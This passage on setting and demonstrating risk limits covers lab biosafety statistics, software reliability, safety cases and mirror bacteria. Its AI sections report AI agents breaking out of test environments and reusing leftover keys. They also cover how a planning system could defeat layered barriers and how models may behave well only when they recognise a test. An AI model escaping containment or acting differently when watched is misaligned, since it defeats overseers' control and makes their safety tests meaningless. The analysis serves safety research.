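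**Disasters of different sizes.** Dutch nuclear rules also make the limit depend on how many people an accident would kill. For more than ten early deaths outside the site, the allowed probability per year is:

1 / (1,000 × deaths²)

This rule permits an accident that kills 100 people once in ten million years, and one that kills 1,000 once in a billion years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, so the rule treats one large disaster as worse than several small ones with the same total deaths. That fits Sunstein's concern about catastrophes, though he does not propose this formula.

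**AI systems.** Neither RAND's security levels nor the AI Kill Switch Act sets a maximum probability of escape. A developer could state one, such as the chance per year that somebody copies its models' weights without permission. If there were five leading developers and people would accept a 1% risk of any of their models being copied this way within ten years, each developer's limit would be about 1 in 5,000 a year. This assumes no customers or partners hold copies.

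Gordon and colleagues report that a Canadian nuclear reactor must have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to shut down when operators demand it. An AI company could also adopt this limit for the off switch of a model running on its own machines.

Choosing a number is much easier than proving that a facility meets it, which may be impossible before the first failure.

### Irreversible but minor

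One objection is that irreversibility alone does little to justify strict containment, as the LLaMA leak suggests. A laboratory that spent a billion pounds to keep a mild cold virus from escaping would be wasting money that could have saved lives elsewhere.

This is right, so no single value of p suits every facility. The acceptable total should depend on how much harm an escape would do. A developer whose model is hardly more capable than ones already on the internet could reasonably accept a 10% or even a 50% chance that it leaks.

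There are two reasons for more caution than this objection suggests. First, small harms become large if they are permanent. A virus that killed 500 people a year would kill 50,000 in a century. Second, people often learn only afterwards that an escape was minor. When LLaMA leaked, there was no record of its misuse to consult. The option argument applies in full when the harm is uncertain, but the objection holds when there is good evidence that the harm is small.

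### Delay can be irreversible too

Containment can also cause deaths, for example when a safety rule delays a vaccine by two years and people die who would have been saved by it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argues that every course of action, including doing nothing, creates risks, so the strongest versions of the precautionary principle would forbid all of them. He calls such a principle "literally paralyzing". The OECD adds that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, because nobody can recover the money spent on a high-security building that turns out to be unnecessary.

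These losses belong in the option calculation as part of the cost of waiting. In the example, they would change the decision once they exceeded 6 units. The calculation has to include irreversible harm on both sides.

Deaths during a delay are permanent, but a government that delays the work this year can usually approve it next year. If it allows an irreversible escape, it can't choose again.

That difference shrinks if somebody else acts in the meantime. Suppose the 49 careful laboratories in the earlier example stop their research and the careless one carries on. The total risk falls from 3.1% to 3.0%, and the world loses nearly all of the benefit. An AI developer that holds back a model could face the same problem if a less careful rival soon publishes a similar one. This is a strong argument against one-sided restraint but a weaker one against a rule that also binds the rival. Developers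 can also use it as an excuse, since each can name a less careful rival.

### When a limit becomes a ban

A demand for near-zero risk could stop almost any research. The European Science Foundation examined four versions of the precautionary principle, the strictest of which would prohibit an activity unless its supporters showed that it carried no appreciable risk. Nobody can show that about rocks from Mars, so the foundation concluded that applying this version would mean cancelling the mission to bring them to Earth.

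The foundation recommended using the best available technology instead, but didn't think that was enough by itself, because it might still leave an unacceptable risk. The foundation therefore kept the limit of one in a million and said that if existing technology couldn't meet it, somebody would have to develop better technology.

Setting a limit above zero means accepting that the feared event may happen. The foundation calls the release of a particle larger than 0.05 micrometres unacceptable "under any circumstance", yet a mission with a one in two million chance of releasing one would meet its limit. In practice, engineers must make such a release very unlikely. Sunstein does not object to this kind of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he describes as quite sensible the weaker versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is only ruled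 out as a reason to refuse to regulate.

A risk limit can be so low that it amounts to a ban. If a regulator extended the Dutch formula to a pandemic with a million deaths, the limit on its annual probability would be one in a million billion. No laboratory could meet that limit, let alone prove that it had. Critics would be right to say that the regulator had banned the work without admitting it.

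A regulator should refuse an experiment, and say why, if its benefits are modest and no available containment keeps the risk of a pandemic acceptably low. Refusing that one experiment leaves most of biology unaffected. Often there is also an option between approval and refusal. Scientists may be able to use a weakened strain that barely spreads, and an AI developer may be able to let customers use a model without giving them its weights. Either would lower the stakes of an escape, so containment would not have to be nearly perfect.

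## Can that reliability be shown before the first failure?

A facility that has never had an escape may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. Statistics can be used to measure how much evidence of safety a clean record provides, and for limits as strict as those in the last section, it provides very little.

### The rule of three

Suppose a facility has completed N trials without a failure, and each trial had the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^N. Statisticians rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The cut-off is very close to 3/N, so this is called the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

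The limit for 50 laboratories over 30 years was 6.7 escapes per million facility-years. Showing that they met it would take about 450,000 facility-years without an escape, or 9,000 years at all 50 laboratories. With one escape, the total would rise to about 710,000 facility-years.

NASA's managers once put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while many of its engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. By January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. That record ruled out only rates above about 12%, so it could not show which estimate was closer. On the 25th flight, *Challenger* broke up after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

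*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares decisions about AI with the decision to launch *Challenger*, and points out that the engineers who opposed the launch had no large trials to draw on either. It argues that people have to work with rough expert judgements when they can't avoid a choice.

### Testing for longer

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, whose chance of catastrophic failure often had to be below one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

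Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

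Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what somebody with no prior idea of the failure rate should expect after a clean record:

chance of lasting a further time t = time so far / (time so far + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If 50 laboratories had gone 20 years without an escape, that would be 1,000 facility-years, and this observer would give them only a 40% chance of completing the next 1,500 facility-years without one.

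Most observers know more than this, such as that a laboratory's builders have built others that worked well. But even if ten earlier projects all met a reliability target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and usually nobody can be sure that the first ten did. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident of extreme reliability after a feasible test must have been nearly as confident before it. That earlier confidence needs evidence from somewhere other than the test.

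Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but these left doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software judging the answers was correct. They also denied having set a universal limit on the reliability people can demonstrate. A nuclear shut-down system with a few lines of code is much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

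### How often laboratories fail

Laboratory workers catch infections often enough for the rate to be estimated. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) reports four infections at BSL-3, the second-highest biosafety level, in about 2,044 laboratory-years of American records from laboratories that handle closely regulated pathogens. The rate per BSL-3 laboratory was therefore at least 0.2% a year, since the 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at other levels. In the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 full-time years of work.

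Most infections among staff don't start a pandemic. For a new, transmissible flu strain, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would lead to worldwide spread at 5% to 60%. Multiplying this by the 0.2% chance of a staff infection per laboratory-year gives a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, which is 15 to 150 times the limit of 6.7 in a million. They offered the calculation as an illustration. It may overstate the risk, because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, or understate it, because some countries have weaker standards.

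The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, thought the estimate far too high for his own work. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) explains that his staff use closed cabinets, work in pairs when handling animals and receive a vaccine matched to the virus. None of the infections in the American records was viral, so he put the rate below 1 in 2,044, then reduced it further for these precautions. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, gives the result as one infection per ten million worker-years, or one per million years for a laboratory with ten workers. After also allowing for drugs and quarantine, Fouchier expected a pandemic once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe, as Daniel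 Rozell remarks in a passage quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis.

In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had left out bacterial infections but kept the years worked by bacteriology laboratories. Even over the full 2,044 laboratory-years, the rule of three allows a rate of up to about 1 in 700 per laboratory-year. He had also assumed that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 100 times less infectious, while they thought a five- to eightfold reduction was more likely. And the American infection rate already reflected the vaccines and treatment that many workers had received, so he counted some of that protection twice.

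Lipsitch and Inglesby were right about the statistics. Fouchier's laboratory may still have been much safer than average, but a single laboratory's record could not show that it was 2,000 times safer.

| | Evidence | Infections per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | At least 1 in 500 |
| Rule of three, viruses only | 0 infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years | Up to 1 in 700, or higher |
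| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | The same records, reduced for precautions | 1 in a million |

Merler and colleagues note that American laboratories reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010, including 11 infections, and that nobody died or infected anyone else. But 11 infections without further spread can't rule out a 24% chance of spread from each, and bacterial infections are a poor guide to influenza.

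Larger counts suggest that infections are more common than people think. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, describes a report that found more than 2,300 laboratory infections between 1979 and 2015. That is about 60 a year, although AIHA gives the average as over 100. The true number must be even higher, because many laboratories don't routinely test their staff's blood for signs of past infection. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, from March 2026, examines how far regular testing of workers could reduce the risk of an escape. Testing would also show how many infections currently go unnoticed.

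Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed the risks for the US government, estimated that American research on potential pandemic pathogens has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year of accidentally causing a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of this research is done in the United States. If so, the worldwide risk from accidents is 0.008% to 0.4% a year, or between 0.2% and 11% over 30 years. A limit of 1% falls inside the 30-year range, so even a detailed assessment can't show whether the world's laboratories meet it. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, called for more basic research into how laboratory accidents happen.

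### When the calculation is wrong

If nobody can test for long enough, an expert can calculate the risk from what is known about the facility's parts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

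Suppose an expert calculates that the risk of disaster is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

Fouchier's estimate shows how much this can matter. Someone might be 99.9% sure that the estimate is right and think that, if it is wrong, the risk is 0.01% a year, the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. They should then expect a pandemic from Fouchier's laboratory about once in ten million years, more than 3,000 times as often as he calculated.

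Serious errors are common enough to make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that the pandemic in their example would kill at least 2 million people, then corrected the figure to 20 million in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015). Rozell's summary repeats the uncorrected figure.

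If the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk would therefore be a good one for a calculated risk of 30%, but not for one this small. Another objection is that no argument would ever be good enough, since any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that adding a second argument, based on different reasoning, makes it less likely that all the arguments are flawed. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million.

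### Counting AI failures

AI developers can run far more trials than a laboratory can. In July 2026 Anthropic reported break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. It found a seventh in August, and its wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

| Runs or transcripts counted | Break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests reviewed by July | 6 in 141,006 | About 4 in 100,000 |
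| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 in 9.2 million | About 8 in 10 million |
| All transcripts searched | 7 in 481 million | About 1.5 in 100 million |

The highest rate in the table is about 3,000 times the lowest, although the number of break-ins hardly changes. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations in which a break-in was very unlikely, such as tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Including them understates the risk in situations where a break-in was more likely.

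Even the 141,006 runs probably include many in which the model had no way out. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. If there were 700 of those, the rate would be 1%.

The rate looks even worse in facility-years, the unit used for laboratories. Anthropic had four incidents in 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Meta each had at least one, so a leading developer's chance of a break-in that year was close to 100%. As far as anyone knows, none of these was an irreversible escape. But even if five developers had kept their weights safe for three years, that would be only 15 facility-years, and each developer's risk of losing its weights could still be as high as 18% a year. Those five developers would need 3,000 years without a loss to show that the risk was below the 1 in 5,000 suggested earlier.

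The runs were not independent trials either. All seven break-ins came from one contractor's wrongly connected exercises, and four came from repeats of a single exercise, so another error like that could cause a hundred break-ins.

The number of separately built test environments is therefore a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of runs. If one of 30 environments were faulty, the true share of faulty environments could be as high as 15%, however many thousands of runs took place in the other 29.

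### Layers that fail together

When nobody can show that one barrier is reliable enough, the obvious answer is to add more. If each of two barriers fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 times. A developer could test each barrier a few hundred times and multiply the two failure rates, instead of testing the pair for centuries.

When one fault defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Each layer in this table fails 1% of the time, but in the last column a tenth of those failures come from a cause that defeats every layer.

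| Layers | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 million billion | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more layers after the second hardly helps. RAND's highest security level for model weights calls for eight independent layers, and most of their value depends on their actually being independent.

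Laboratories have had common-cause failures of this kind. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they believed it was harmless. These incidents could have happened even with the air filters, sealed doors and protective suits all working perfectly.

Layers can also fail together without a shared fault, because some situations are hard for all of them. Two guards on the same wall may never speak to each other, but both will see less in fog. Suppose each guard misses an intruder 1% of the time overall, one night in ten is foggy, and all the misses happen on foggy nights. Each guard then misses 10% of the time in fog. If their misses on those nights are independent, both miss the intruder 1% of the time in fog, or once in 1,000 over all nights. That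 is ten times the rate of once in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

The same thing happens with software. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

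Testing can't show that versions fail independently at the levels of reliability that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Testers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure.

### When the contained thing can plan

A virus escapes by accident, such as when a glove tears or a filter fails, so its chance of escaping depends on how often such accidents happen. A prisoner can also search for weak points. If a building has ten doors and each independently has a 1% chance of being unlocked, someone who tries one at random gets out 1% of the time, while someone who tries them all gets out almost 10% of the time.

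Planning also weakens barriers placed one behind another. Suppose there are two, and each is open at random one day in 100. Both are open on the same day about once in 27 years, but a prisoner who can slip through the first and hide until the second opens needs only about 200 days on average. OpenAI's agents benefited similarly in July when they used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

This is why multiplying the failure rates of separate layers doesn't give the chance that an AI system that plans will get past all of them, even if the layers share no fault. The system becomes a common cause of failure because it can choose the order in which it attacks them. Prisons have the same problem, but they can usually recapture an escaped prisoner and repair the weak point.

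A system that plans may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, whether or not it is right. Such a model would pass 10,000 tests if it recognised them all, and a trustworthy model would pass them too. The results would therefore leave the chance that the model is untrustworthy at 1%, even though the rule of three would put its failure rate in tests below 0.03%.

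Disguised tests are more useful. If one test in ten fooled such a model, and it misbehaved whenever it was fooled, 50 tests would catch it more than 99% of the time. However, it is hard to know whether any of the tests fooled the model.

Some evidence suggests that current models respond to being watched. When Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, the model was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm. Anthropic also tested newer models on a copy of the Mythos 5 incident, and those models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the test could not show what they would do on the real internet.

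The testers also have to think of the right situation. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and the company's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. It has since added such exercises, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

A better test of containment is to have skilled people or other AI systems look for its weakest point and try to break out. This can reveal holes and give a rough idea of how hard the barriers are to defeat, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that they would hold a system that is better at hacking than the testers.

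### Safety cases

Industries that can't prove a failure rate by testing often follow prescribed good practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing. Good practice probably helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much.

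A safety case brings the evidence together in an argument about one particular system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also addresses the stage before release. Starting there is sensible because most of the break-ins in 2026 happened before or outside normal use.

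Such a case might claim that a model cannot leave its test environment. It would divide this into smaller claims: that the environment has no route to the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the model in time. Each claim would need evidence, such as a network scan or a timed drill. Writing this down gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. In June 2026, a reviewer could have asked what OpenAI's staff were meant to do when an alarm went off, and found that they might let the test continue.

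A safety case can be wrong in the same ways as any other argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that writes its own safety case as a release date approaches is likely to make the same kind of mistake.

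A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence that a safety case can contain. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, and the real system may differ from that description. Someone could prove that a test environment has no way out, and the model could still escape because a technician connected the environment to the wrong network.

### Organisms that depend on the laboratory

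Scientists can change an organism so that it can't live outside the lab, instead of strengthening the physical barriers around it. In 2015 two American teams reported strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that needed a nutrient not found in nature. One team tested about 100 billion cells without the nutrient and found no survivors.

The rule of three works well here because each cell is a trial and cells are easy to grow in large numbers. The result puts the survival rate below about 3 in 100 billion, more than 300 times lower than the old NIH limit of one in 100 million. A spilled litre containing a trillion cells could still leave up to 30 survivors.

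These trials also share causes, because all the cells have almost the same genes and face the same test conditions. If something in soil or an animal's gut could replace the missing nutrient, it might save all of them.

Dependence also protects people only from organisms that have it. Scientists often study a dangerous virus to learn how it behaves in nature, and they may not be able to learn that from a crippled version. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention that biological containment might make flu strains used in animal experiments less likely to spread among people.

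AI developers could build in a similar dependence by encrypting a model's weights so that they run only on chips that hold a secret key. A stolen file would then be useless on other machines. But the weights have to be decrypted to run, and a thief who got the key or the decrypted weights could run the model anywhere.

### Mirror bacteria

The remaining option is not to build the thing. In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed this in *Science* for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life uses the same set of forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set.

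Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The scientists feared that it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders make clear they won't support the work, unless compelling evidence emerges that these fears are wrong.

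They did not think engineered dependence was enough. Someone could make a mistake or remove the safeguard on purpose, and once one laboratory had built a safe version, others would find it much easier to build an unsafe one.

This argument doesn't need an accurate value for p. If an escape could be that harmful and nobody could recall the organism, even the lowest chance of escape that a laboratory could demonstrate would be too high. Stopping would also mean giving up little. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and scientists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without building a whole cell. Some members of the group had hoped to create mirror life but gave up the idea.

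Scientists held further meetings in 2025, including in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Neither the meetings nor the recommendation binds laboratories, though nobody appears to have announced plans to create it.

The harder disagreement is about where research towards mirror bacteria should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in cells, could produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, has defended continued research on such molecules. If governments ban only the finished bacterium, scientists could legally complete most of the steps towards it. The ban would then have to stop a much smaller project that more laboratories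 could carry out.
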